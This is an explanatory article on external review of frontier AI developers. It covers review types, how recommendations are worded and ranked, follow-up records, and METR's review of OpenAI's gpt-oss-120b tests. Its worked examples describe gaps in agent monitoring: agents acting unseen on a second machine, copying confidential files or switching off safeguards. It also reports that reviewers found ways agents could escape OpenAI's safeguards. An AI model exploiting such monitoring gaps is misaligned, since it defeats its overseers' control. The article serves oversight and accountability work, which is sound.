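# Periodic external review of frontier AI developers and its recommendations

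## What external review of an AI developer is

An external review of a frontier AI developer is an examination of the company's safety practices or safety claims by people it does not employ, who report their findings in writing. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Findings are what the reviewers observed or concluded, and the reviewers may add recommendations about what the developer should do in response. The developer can usually reject a recommendation, because nearly all of these reviews are done by agreement rather than required by law.

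Much of the information that bears on safety at these companies is confidential, and some of it should stay that way, since a full description of a safeguard helps anyone who wants to get round it. Customers, insurers and legislators therefore mostly have to take the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaving the judgement to the company has two weaknesses. The company's staff cannot foresee every risk of a system they built themselves, and groupthink makes their blind spots worse. They also work under commercial pressure, which can push a safety team to narrow its checks or sign off early to meet a release date. External review is meant to reduce both problems by showing the confidential material to an outsider who has no stake in the release date.

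### Four activities that people confuse with it

Suppose a developer uses AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) to write code and run experiments inside the company, and claims that its monitoring catches dangerous behaviour. Monitoring software reads the record of each agent's actions and flags anything alarming for staff to investigate. An external reviewer would read the monitor's code, find out which agents it covers, ask the staff on duty what they do with a flag, and try to think of actions that the software would miss. The reviewer would then report on whether the claim holds and advise the developer on what to fix.

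OpenAI underwent something close to this kind of review in 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. The two worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several ways agents could have escaped the safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

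Testing a model is narrower. The tester gives the model tasks and records what it does. In the monitoring case, this could establish how often the model tries something dangerous or how well it hides the attempt, but not whether anyone at the company would notice. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and METR began measuring performance on a suite of software tasks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, whereas the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally.

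An audit against a fixed standard uses criteria set before the audit begins. For example, a standard might require software to screen every agent session and a person to read each serious flag within a day. The auditor would sample the records and certify whether the company conforms, but would not judge whether a day is soon enough. Frontier AI has few such settled standards so far, and people in the field use the word "audit" more loosely. Brundage and colleagues use it for rigorous outside checks of a developer's claims and practices that draw on deep access to confidential information. They sort these audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company supplies. At level 4, which they accept is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. A good external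 review with confidential access would count as a low-level audit under their definition.

Graders work from published documents alone. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes how the French nonprofit SaferAI graded developers' published safety policies in July 2025. SaferAI scored each policy on 65 criteria, from 0% where the policy omitted the matter to 100% for exemplary measures. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a similar exercise. A grader of the monitoring claim would mark what the company had published about its monitor, so a company with a well-written plan and a broken monitor could score well. A grade can also understate a company's safety work, and Google DeepMind objected that SaferAI had not counted all of its safety efforts.

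External reviewers of AI developers, unlike inspectors from a regulator with legal powers, cannot choose the scope of a review, demand monitoring logs or penalise a company that withholds them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported in September 2026 that no law required outside evaluation, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. Even government testers may depend on consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with two of them, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Such testing can still be effective. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack on them that succeeded about half the time.

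### Safety frameworks and risk reports

Reviewers often start from a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, describes the usual process in two stages. The developer first assesses whether a model crosses a capability threshold, for example by giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer applies mitigations, such as monitoring agents, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A framework gives the reviewer a standard for judging the company, but the company wrote it, and a reviewer who checks only what it covers will miss what it leaves out. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies with their own list of four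 risk categories and found that the policies fully covered information security but only partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence.

A risk report is a developer's own argument about how much risk its models pose. It should contain its claims, the evidence for them and the assumptions that connect the two, so a reviewer can examine the reasoning as well as the test results. The Forum lists faults to look for, including selective use of favourable data, circular argument, and treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. A developer makes the last mistake if it concludes that its agents did nothing dangerous in March because the monitor flagged nothing that month. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an outside assessment of several companies, not a developer's own report, despite its similar name.

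### The Frontier Model Forum's types of assessment

In its August 2025 report, the Forum sorts third-party assessments by function. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods, and supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff time it lacks. The table applies the Forum's types to the monitoring claim and lists the main weakness the Forum sees in each of the first five.

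| Function | Type | What the assessor would do about the monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Replication testing | Rerun the developer's detection tests and compare the numbers | High cost; models vary from run to run |
| Confirmation | Methodology review | Ask whether the tests cover the behaviour that matters and whether the scoring is sound, without rerunning them | Misses errors in how staff ran the tests |
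| Confirmation | Holistic review | Trace the argument from the detection rate to the conclusion that the agents are safe to use | Sees the design on paper, at one point in time |
| Robustness | Open-ended assessment | Design an independent study of what agents do and what the monitor flags | Quality varies; qualified assessors are scarce |
| Robustness | Adversarial testing | Try to get harmful actions past the monitor | Depends on the tester's skill; real attackers may find other routes |
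| Supplementation | Specialist help | Build new detection tests for the developer's staff to use | Does little to check the developer's claim |

METR's review of OpenAI's tests on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was a methodology review. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company had deliberately trained the model towards dangerous uses to see how bad the worst case might be. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat this training, so OpenAI asked them to criticise the method instead. The Forum adds that such reviews are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design of its tests.

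The Forum's members are the companies under review, and its typology reflects this by letting developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the work goes. The Forum lists actionable recommendations as one mark of a good assessment, but does not describe a procedure for recording what the developer did with them.

### The review loop

A complete review has seven steps, and the last leads back to the first.

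1. The developer and the reviewer agree the scope: which claim, which systems, which period. For the monitoring claim they might include agents that work inside the company and leave out those that customers use.
2. The developer gives access to documents, code, logs and staff. Sometimes it hosts an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the company for weeks or months.
3. The reviewer writes the findings, for instance that the monitor never sees what an agent does on a second machine.
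4. The reviewer turns findings into recommendations and gives each a priority level, such as "high-urgency". Extending the monitor to the second machine would rank above tidying its documentation.
5. The developer responds to each recommendation in writing. It accepts, partly accepts or refuses, and gives reasons.
6. Somebody carries out the follow-up, a later check on whether the developer did what it accepted. Here that means having an agent act on the second machine again and seeing whether a flag appears. If one does, the reviewer can record closure: the recommendation needs no further follow-up, for a stated reason.
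7. The next review begins, on a set date or after a trigger such as a serious incident, and takes up whatever is still open.

Most current arrangements are weaker after the third step. The largest count of what happens later is Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, published in November 2026. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that appeared between March 2023 and August 2026, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a concrete measure, such as a model change or a new safeguard, and credited it to the finding. The 154 therefore include any faults that developers repaired without saying so, which makes the figure better evidence that records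 are missing than that repairs were not made. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer left a fault unrepaired or repaired it without reporting it.

Follow-up can be missing even when reviewers had deep access. According to CNA, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes. Repeat assessments are also rare. Describing practice in December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found one-off assessments and companies that frequently updated their systems without giving assessors the access to reassess them. Some later plans include repeat assessments. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* exercise to be repeated periodically, and OpenAI and the research nonprofit Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027.

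The scope set for an external review can leave gaps from the start. OpenAI signed up four outside organisations in November 2026, but the blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them was assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### A short history, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluation of unreleased models since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Later that year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that developers should not be the only ones making decisions about training and releasing such models. They named six conditions for useful external scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise.

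Governments then got sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and explain how, "if at all", it involved outsiders in assessing risk. Companies could therefore comply without involving any outsiders. The commitments still helped to produce documents that outsiders could examine, and SaferAI ran its first round of scoring that October.

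Reviews with published recommendations followed in 2025. In October, METR (2025) published an account of its advice on OpenAI's open-weight tests and the company's response. Brundage and colleagues place METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach their level 1.

### Who the reviewers are

By late 2026 the main organisations were these:

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures how well models work on their own and also reviews companies' safeguards and risk arguments.
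- Redwood Research studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and has arranged for six of its people to spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce agreed to a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, which it describes in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
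- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, and since the "primary audience" for its work at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, the work sits closer to supplementation than to review.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.
- Palisade Research studies the capabilities of AI systems more generally.
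- Accenture, a consulting firm, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026 while it also had other business with the company, NPR reported.
- UK AISI tests models before release on behalf of the British government.
- CAISI does the same for the American government, and also looks for security flaws in finished products.
- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for audits, and its staff include the corresponding author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.
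- The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories on the independence and openness that embedded evaluation needs, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

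## How recommendations are worded and ranked

A reviewer who finds a gap in a developer's monitoring has to tell the developer what to do about it. Whoever follows up can check only for what was recommended, so the wording matters. Ranking matters too, because a safety team rarely has the staff to act on every recommendation at once.

Government auditors have long experience of both problems. Paul (2026), in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, describes the conditions under which American federal agencies carry out their auditors' recommendations. Paul, a former assistant inspector general, concludes that clear recommendations are easier to close, while vague ones and those that cover several deficiencies at once are difficult.

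### The parts of a usable recommendation

A usable recommendation has six parts. Take again the monitor that never sees what an agent does on a second machine. A full recommendation about it would contain:

- the finding: the monitor records nothing an agent does after it logs in to another machine;
- the risk: an agent could copy confidential files or switch off a safeguard without anyone noticing;
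- the action: extend the monitor to every machine that agents can reach;
- the owner: the head of the team that runs the agents' computing systems;
- the deadline: 60 days, or before the next model starts work inside the company, if that is sooner;
- the evidence: a tester has an agent attempt forbidden actions on a second machine, and staff read a flag for each within a day.

Each recommendation should state the finding behind it, so the developer can tell whether a different fix would work, and the risk it addresses, so people can rank it against the others. Its owner should be a named post, because otherwise each team can assume another is responsible.

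Evidence is probably the part of a recommendation that reviewers most easily neglect, because specifying it forces them to decide in advance what would satisfy them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the information an auditor can ask for into structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, designs of controls), operational (interviews, incident records) and technical (logs, code). They write about auditors who report to a company's own board, but the categories also apply to external review. A new policy shows that the company decided to extend the monitor, but reviewers need the logs to check whether it did. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to become outdated quickly, as models and methods of attack change, and assurance about who may take which decision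 to last longest. A recommendation about a misuse filter should therefore include a date for a retest.

A common fault is to bundle several actions into one recommendation. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) advised Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Paul notes that auditors generally give credit only for full implementation. If the company appointed the officer and did nothing else, the whole recommendation would therefore stay open and the appointment would get no credit. Three separate recommendations would avoid this.

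How easily a recommendation can be closed is a poor measure of its worth. Many federal recommendations take years to close because the problems behind them are structurally difficult. A reviewer judged by the share of recommendations closed would have a reason to recommend easy changes.

### Prescribing an action or an outcome

The monitoring recommendation prescribes an action. The reviewer could have prescribed an outcome instead, for example that staff find out within a day about at least 99% of the forbidden actions agents attempt on any machine. The developer could then meet it in another way, such as barring agents from second machines, which might be cheaper and safer.

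Prescribing an action works when the reviewer knows the remedy and an outsider can see whether it has been carried out. It fails if the company replaces the system before the deadline or if the reviewer has misunderstood the system, which is a real danger after a few weeks on site. The developer may also do exactly what the reviewer asked without reducing the risk. TechTarget's *GAO* reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested that the Department of Veterans Affairs independently update the cost estimate and master schedule for its new electronic health records. The department began the project in 2018 and expects to finish in 2031. An auditor can easily check for both documents, but the department could produce them and still miss that date.

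Recommending an outcome is better than prescribing a method when the developer's engineers know more than the reviewer about how to reach it and someone can measure whether they have reached it. Many outcomes that matter at an AI company are hard to measure. For example, a developer could meet a target of "no agent escapes this year" by luck if escapes are rare anyway.

Tests can substitute for real events, but the number of attempts limits what they can show. If 1 forbidden action in 100 gets past the monitor, a tester who makes 60 attempts will see no misses about 55% of the time (0.99 to the power of 60). With 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%, so 300 attempts without a miss are fair evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real agent would do. A developer who knows the test set can tune the monitor to pass it,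 so the tester should keep the attempts secret until the day of the test.

A mixed form avoids some of these failures. The reviewer names a default action and lets the developer substitute another measure that passes the same test.

### A specimen from the AI Safety Index

The Institute's July edition, which graded nine companies on public material and a survey, gives each company three or four "key recommendations". One of the four for Anthropic is to "treat prevention as seriously as interpretability/detection". Researchers hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will let them detect dangerous intentions.

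This advice seems to be based on an objection by one member of the Future of Life Institute's expert panel, who argues that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", because it deals with most problems but not all, and because it draws attention to the inside of the model and away from the setting in which people use it. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't make clear what Anthropic should do.

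If Anthropic announced next year that it had followed the recommendation, nobody could check. "Seriously" might refer to money, staff, publications or influence over release decisions, and the recommendation gives no starting figure for any of them. "Prevention" is also vague. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that detect dangerous exchanges in order to block them, so they arguably belong on both sides of the comparison. The Institute lists them among the industry's constructive attempts, which its panellists nonetheless judged "entirely inadequate". Depending on how strictly the recommendation is read, Anthropic had either complied before July or might never comply. The recommendation also has no owner, deadline or test.

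A rewrite has to choose between at least two meanings. If the advice concerns research effort, it could ask Anthropic to publish how many staff-years it spends on detection and on prevention, under agreed definitions, and to make the two equal by the end of 2027. An outsider could check that, but the company might spend the extra effort badly. If the advice concerns what AI agents are able to do, a version with an invented finding and invented figures might read:

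> AI agents inside the company can send data out, change access rights and switch off monitoring, and staff learn of it only from a later alert. An agent acting against instructions could do lasting damage before anyone responds. By 31 March 2027 the head of security should ensure that none of these actions takes effect until a person approves it. The recommendation closes when an outside tester has made 300 attempts, 100 for each action, without giving the company advance notice of the methods, and none has taken effect without approval.

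With this wording, Anthropic and a critic could disagree about whether the recommendation was wise, but they would have little room to disagree about whether the company had carried it out. However, finding no failures in 100 attempts only supports a failure rate below about 3% for each action, which may be too weak an assurance for something as serious as switching off the monitoring.

The Institute grades from outside, so it could not have written this version. But it could have asked for something outsiders can see, such as a published list of the actions that agents need approval to take.

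Some of its other advice is easier to check. It tells OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and a reader can look for that power in the next edition of OpenAI's safety framework. It also tells OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use begins. It supports this with the finding that, by OpenAI's own disclosure, external testing finished only after a period of such use. By contrast, it tells Mistral to "improve weak safety benchmark performance" without setting a target, so a gain of one point would satisfy the recommendation.

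### Severity, urgency and cost

Ranking by severity puts the worst possible harm first. Ranking by urgency puts first whatever will suffer soonest from delay, and METR took this approach when it marked six items in its advice to OpenAI "high-urgency". Ranking by expected risk reduction per unit of cost starts with whatever removes the most risk for each week of work. The formula for the last is

value = p × L × r ÷ c

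where p is the yearly probability of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of the risk that the recommendation would remove, and c is the cost of carrying it out.

The following example is invented. A reviewer has three recommendations for one developer and measures losses in arbitrary units.

| Recommendation | Yearly probability | Loss | Share of risk removed | Cost in staff-weeks | Time before delay does harm | Value per staff-week |
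|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can copy the model's weights (its parameters) | 0.1% | 20,000 | 50% | 100 | 6 months | 0.1 |
| Extend the monitor to second machines | 4% | 500 | 80% | 20 | 3 months | 0.8 |
| Retest the misuse filter before a launch | 10% | 200 | 50% | 20 | 3 weeks | 0.5 |

For the monitor, 0.04 × 500 × 0.8 gives 16 units of risk removed per year, and dividing by 20 staff-weeks gives 0.8. The three methods produce three orders:

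- by severity: weights, monitor, filter;
- by urgency: filter, monitor, weights;
- by value per staff-week: monitor, filter, weights.

Ranking by severity requires no probabilities, which is its main advantage when nobody has good estimates. It is also defensible when a loss would be so large that no later success could make up for it. But a developer who followed it strictly would spend 100 staff-weeks on the weights while the two problems that need less work remained unfixed. Ranking by urgency helps prevent missed deadlines, but a steady supply of small problems with near deadlines can delay work on a large one for years.

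Value per staff-week is the best guide if the numbers are right, but they seldom will be. If the estimated loss from stolen weights were ten times higher, at 200,000, the recommendation to prevent it would score 1.0 and move from last place to first. A careful reviewer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about an event that has never happened. It would be more honest to give ranges and say which recommendations keep their rank across them.

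The reviewer also has limited information about costs. The developer knows more but has an interest in overstating them. The reviewer could publish its estimate of how much risk each fix would remove, and the developer could give its cost estimate in its written response, so that a later reviewer can compare it with the actual cost. The risk estimates also need revision after each fix, because two measures against the same attack do not remove twice as much risk as one.

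### Why multiplying scores misleads

A reviewer who distrusts such estimates may turn to a risk matrix, a table that converts ratings for frequency and severity into priority levels. Users often rate each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Cox (2008) reports in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that national and international standards, including an American military one, encouraged many organisations to adopt matrices, but that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

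Multiplying scores of this kind treats them as amounts, but they are ordinal, so they give only a ranking. A severity of 5 is worse than a 4, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad.

For the invented recommendations, suppose a likelihood of 1 means a yearly probability under 1%, 2 means 1% to 5%, and 3 means 5% to 20%. Suppose also that a severity of 3 means a loss of 100 to 1,000 units and 5 means a loss above 10,000. The weights then score 1 × 5 = 5, the monitor 2 × 3 = 6 and the filter 3 × 3 = 9. The expected loss, which is probability times loss, is 20 units a year for all three, so the matrix ranks equal risks differently. If the loss from stolen weights rises to 200,000 units, their expected loss becomes 200 units a year, ten times that of either of the others, but they still score 5 and rank last.

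*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this fault "risk inversion" and illustrates it with Cox's example about fuel leaks. The fault is particularly worrying when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. Developers face this mixture of hazards, which ranges from everyday misuse to catastrophe.

The boundaries between categories are also arbitrary, an objection that eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) takes from Cox. If the line between likelihoods 2 and 3 moves from 5% to 3%, the monitor's score rises from 6 to 9 and ties with the filter's, though nothing at the company has changed. The numbers assigned to the levels are arbitrary too. If the severity levels were numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, their order would stay the same, but the weights' score would go from the lowest to the highest.

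Risk matrices are also coarse. According to Talbot's (2018) summary, Cox's analysis implies that they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A five-by-five matrix has 25 cells, but multiplying the row and column scores gives only 14 different values, so a review that ranks forty recommendations this way must have ties.

Talbot, a risk consultant, still defends risk matrices. In his experience they bring some consistency, keep workshops on track and direct decision-makers to the biggest risks, though he concedes that they mislead when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or have an agenda. A matrix could reasonably be used for a first sort that separates trivial items from the rest, but it should not decide the order of the top items, and a developer should not be the only one to fill it in.

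### Agreement among experts

Recommendations can be ranked by asking experts how much they agree with each one. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Their paper, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, listed 50 practices that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence might adopt, and respondents on average agreed with all 50. Five practices each had 98% agreement: risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, restrictions on how people use models, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

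The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Nearly all the experts surveyed supported outside audits, three years before METR and Redwood Research sent people to work inside OpenAI. The results don't help a company decide what to do first, because five practices tie for the top and respondents could approve of every practice without giving any up. To rank the practices, a survey would have to make respondents choose between them, for instance by dividing a fixed budget.

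### The Government Accountability Office's priority list

GAO makes so many recommendations that it has to choose which to emphasise. It made 1,173 new ones in the 2026 fiscal year and 1,833 the year before. It picks some of those that agencies have not yet implemented as "priority recommendations" that deserve the agency head's personal attention. GAO makes this choice by judgement rather than by calculating a score. Its *Priority Recommendations* lists the grounds: carrying them out could save large sums, improve decisions by Congress or the executive on major issues, eliminate fraud and mismanagement, or make sure that programmes obey the law.

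Since 2015 GAO has sent the heads of key agencies letters that list these items but add no new recommendations. According to Legis1, the 2026 letter on defence was addressed to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Congress can follow up by holding hearings, withholding money or writing a recommendation into law. Since December 2022 a statute has required GAO to identify further steps Congress could take.

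The figures for six agencies come from GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a series with one summary per agency, and from TechTarget's reporting and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*.

| Agency and period | First list | Implemented | Left the list for other reasons | Added | Latest list | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense, May 2025 to June 2026 | 79 | 17 | 16 | 7 | 53 | GAO |
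| Homeland Security, May 2025 to July 2026 | 39 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 39 | GAO |
| Veterans Affairs, May 2025 to May 2026 | 29 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 30 | TechTarget |
| National Intelligence, May 2025 to June 2026 | 14 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 | ExecutiveGov |
| State, April 2025 to September 2026 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 9 | GAO |
| Management and Budget, August 2024 to August 2026 | 37 | 11 | 13 | 7 | 20 | GAO |

Excluding the Office of Management and Budget, whose figures cover two years, the agencies implemented 31 of 174 priority recommendations (18%) over periods of 12 to 17 months. By contrast, GAO reported in January 2026 that agencies across the government had implemented 77% of the recommendations it made five years earlier, according to a GAO letter quoted by NASA Watch. NASA's rate was 72%, but it had implemented none of its priority recommendations since August 2025.

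These figures do not show whether the priority label works. The 77% covers five years of progress on everything GAO recommended in one year. The 18% covers about one year of progress on items that GAO chose partly because they were still open, and such items tend to be the hard ones. At that pace, agencies would finish nearly 60% of the original list in five years. Judging the label would require comparing priority items with equally old and difficult ones that lack it.

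A shrinking list of priority recommendations can give a false impression of progress. The list for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence fell from 14 items to 6, but the office had implemented only one. GAO removed the priority label from the other eight. A reviewer of AI developers who keeps a priority list should publish the reason whenever an item leaves it.

### Short lists, complete lists and who sees them

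A short list helps because attention and staff are scarce. Paul found that recommendations advance when leaders make them a priority, that agencies lack the resources to carry out everything, and that a clear ranking by risk helps them address the most consequential recommendations first. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025*, the Defense Department had over 1,300 open recommendations in May 2025. The 79 priority items were about 6% of them.

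A developer may treat anything left off a short list of recommendations as optional, and reviewers can leave out an awkward item without anyone noticing. A complete list guards against both problems, but it lets a developer build a good record by completing easy items. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had an overall implementation rate of 88% in the same year that it completed 2 of its 29 priority recommendations. The two figures cover different sets of recommendations, but a department that published only the overall rate would look very good.

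Reviewers can keep both a complete list of recommendations and a short list of the most important ones. In September 2026, the public page of the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) listed 1,051 unimplemented recommendations, with a separate view of those it expected to do the most good. For an AI developer, the short list could go to the chief executive and the board, and the complete list to the teams that implement the recommendations.

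It is harder to decide whether to publish the lists. When a public list makes the same demand of several companies, each has less excuse to say that acting would give its rivals an advantage. In July the Institute told Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make the thresholds in their safety frameworks measurable or quantitative. But shared lists can become generic. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek got the same three recommendations word for word, although the Institute credited Z.ai with some useful incident-response infrastructure and Alibaba Cloud with a safety strategy spanning two teams.

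Each developer's list of recommendations can specify the machine, the code and the method of attack if it is kept private. Engineers need these details, but they should not be published until the vulnerability is fixed. But a private list leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the developer dealt with the hard items or only the easy ones. A partial public version, with each item's number, general subject, priority level, deadline and current status, would solve part of this problem. Where even the subject would help an attacker, the reviewer can publish only the number and priority level until the developer has fixed the vulnerability. The reviewer and the developer should agree on the public fields before the review starts, because a developer that has already seen the findings will have more reason to bargain over what is published.

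## How developers respond and how follow-up is recorded

After the developer responds to a recommendation, follow-up continues until the reviewer records that it is closed and why. The reason matters because "closed" alone can describe very different outcomes. For example, a reviewer might recommend that a developer extend its monitor to the second machines its agents use. The reviewer could close this item as implemented once a test confirms the change, or as no longer applicable if the developer stops letting agents use second machines. The reviewer might also give up and close it after the developer has refused for three years.

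### Comply or explain

Under a "comply or explain" rule, the recipient of a recommendation may refuse it but must give reasons. American transport law contains a strict version. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires a written reply within 90 days. The Secretary must state an intention to adopt all of the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse it, and must give a timetable for whatever is adopted and detailed reasons for whatever is refused. The NTSB must then publish the recommendation and the reply in a free public database.

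Under the rule, a recipient who doesn't respond breaks the law, and one who gives a bad reason for refusing a recommendation is open to criticism. But the rule doesn't ensure that reasons are good, and a recipient who dislikes refusing openly can accept a recommendation and then do very little. For airline safety, the U.S. Code addresses part of this problem by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to send Congress and the NTSB a yearly list of the recommendations the department has accepted but not finished, with an explanation for every missed deadline.

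This duty applies to a government department but not, under the same section, to airlines or manufacturers. A reviewer of an AI developer would need the developer to agree to an equivalent duty, preferably before the review starts.

### What a developer says and what a reviewer checks

A developer may honestly but mistakenly report that it has extended a monitor. Its engineers may have missed a group of machines, or a later change may have switched the monitor off. The reviewer can check the claim by reading the new documentation, inspecting the code, or repeating the test that exposed the fault. Repeating the test gives the best evidence, but it takes the most time and requires access that the reviewer may have lost when the review ended.

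The record should keep the developer's claim separate from the reviewer's verdict and state what kind of check the reviewer made. In 2025, OpenAI and METR published differing accounts of the same recommendations.

### The review of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or add safeguards, and anyone can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). OpenAI therefore trained versions of the model for dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity, and tested whether they reached "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they did not.

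OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang as outside reviewers of the method. According to METR, the reviewers received an early draft of the paper describing the method, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. They also questioned the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss-120b experiments after receiving the advice, so the reviewers could still influence them.

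The review had a narrow scope. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation was in scope if it concerned additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities ("elicitation"), was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out by OpenAI in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the company had assumed. For example, the review did not cover a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then published the new weights.

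METR made 17 recommendations: 7 on elicitation, 6 on additional tests, 1 on a safeguard and 3 requesting other information. It marked 6 as high-urgency. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the result on that test could decide whether a model counted as High.

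| High-urgency recommendation | What OpenAI did, according to METR | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are robust | Corrected a version that overestimated performance and reran all models | Implemented |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added artificial examples with deliberate errors | Implemented |
| Plot how biology and cybersecurity results change with more computing at test time | Published a plot for one test | Implemented |
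| State what resources a weak attacker is assumed to have | Defined the attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from failures of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for "High" and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but published no clear criteria | Partly addressed |

METR checked these items by reading the published paper. It did not rerun the fine-tuning, so its verdicts establish that OpenAI reported the work but are weaker evidence of how well OpenAI did it. METR was also fairly generous about the plots, since it had asked for them in both fields and accepted one. OpenAI says it added plots for both.

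In one of its responses, OpenAI added a test to check its ProtocolQA results. The test has three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures that are not available online. ProtocolQA's published procedures could have been in a model's training data, but these are much less likely to have been. Twelve experts with doctorates took the new test, and every model scored below their 80th percentile score of 36.4%.

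### OpenAI's reasons for refusing

OpenAI counts the three reviewers' recommendations together. It received 22 and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high-urgency. It published its reasons for refusing the other 3 high-urgency recommendations. None of those 3 matches any of METR's six recommendations.

A reviewer asked OpenAI to apply "best-of-N", in which the model makes several attempts and the best is kept, to all its tests. OpenAI replied that it had done some of this elsewhere and expected little gain from a full rerun. This may be right, but the company did not estimate the gain. It also lists a trial of a similar technique in its cybersecurity tests as a recommendation it implemented, so "partly accepted" might have described its answer better.

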